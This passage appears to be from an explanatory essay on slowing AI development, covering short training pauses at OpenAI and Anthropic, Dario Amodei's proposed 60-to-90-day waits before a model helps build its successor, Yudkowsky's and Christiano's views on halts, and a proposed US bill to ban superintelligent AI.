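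The pauses companies have made so far are measured in weeks. Rodriguez says OpenAI stopped its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Rodriguez thinks companies can't go much further alone, because a company that holds back may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals.

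Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop its successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the wait, and Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next. Even if every wait lasted the full 90 days and stopped all progress, it would take about 125 of them in a row to delay AI by 31 years.

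Amodei rejects anything like a generation-long halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he expects benefits from it and partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build it first. A halt only in the United States would leave China free to continue, which is why Yudkowsky wants an international one.

Christiano supports a real pause, but only until alignment and security are much better. That might take less than a generation if he is right that people now alive can make enough progress. If they can't, his condition could take as long to meet as Yudkowsky's.

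One American proposal would give amplified people all the time they needed. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. As WLRN reports, a summary of the bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance", so the ban would cover AGI too. Casar renewed the call after Amodei published his proposals, writing that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If amplified people decided that they could build AGI safely, they would have to persuade Congress to repeal the ban.

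The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. In September President Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". If he vetoed a ban, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.
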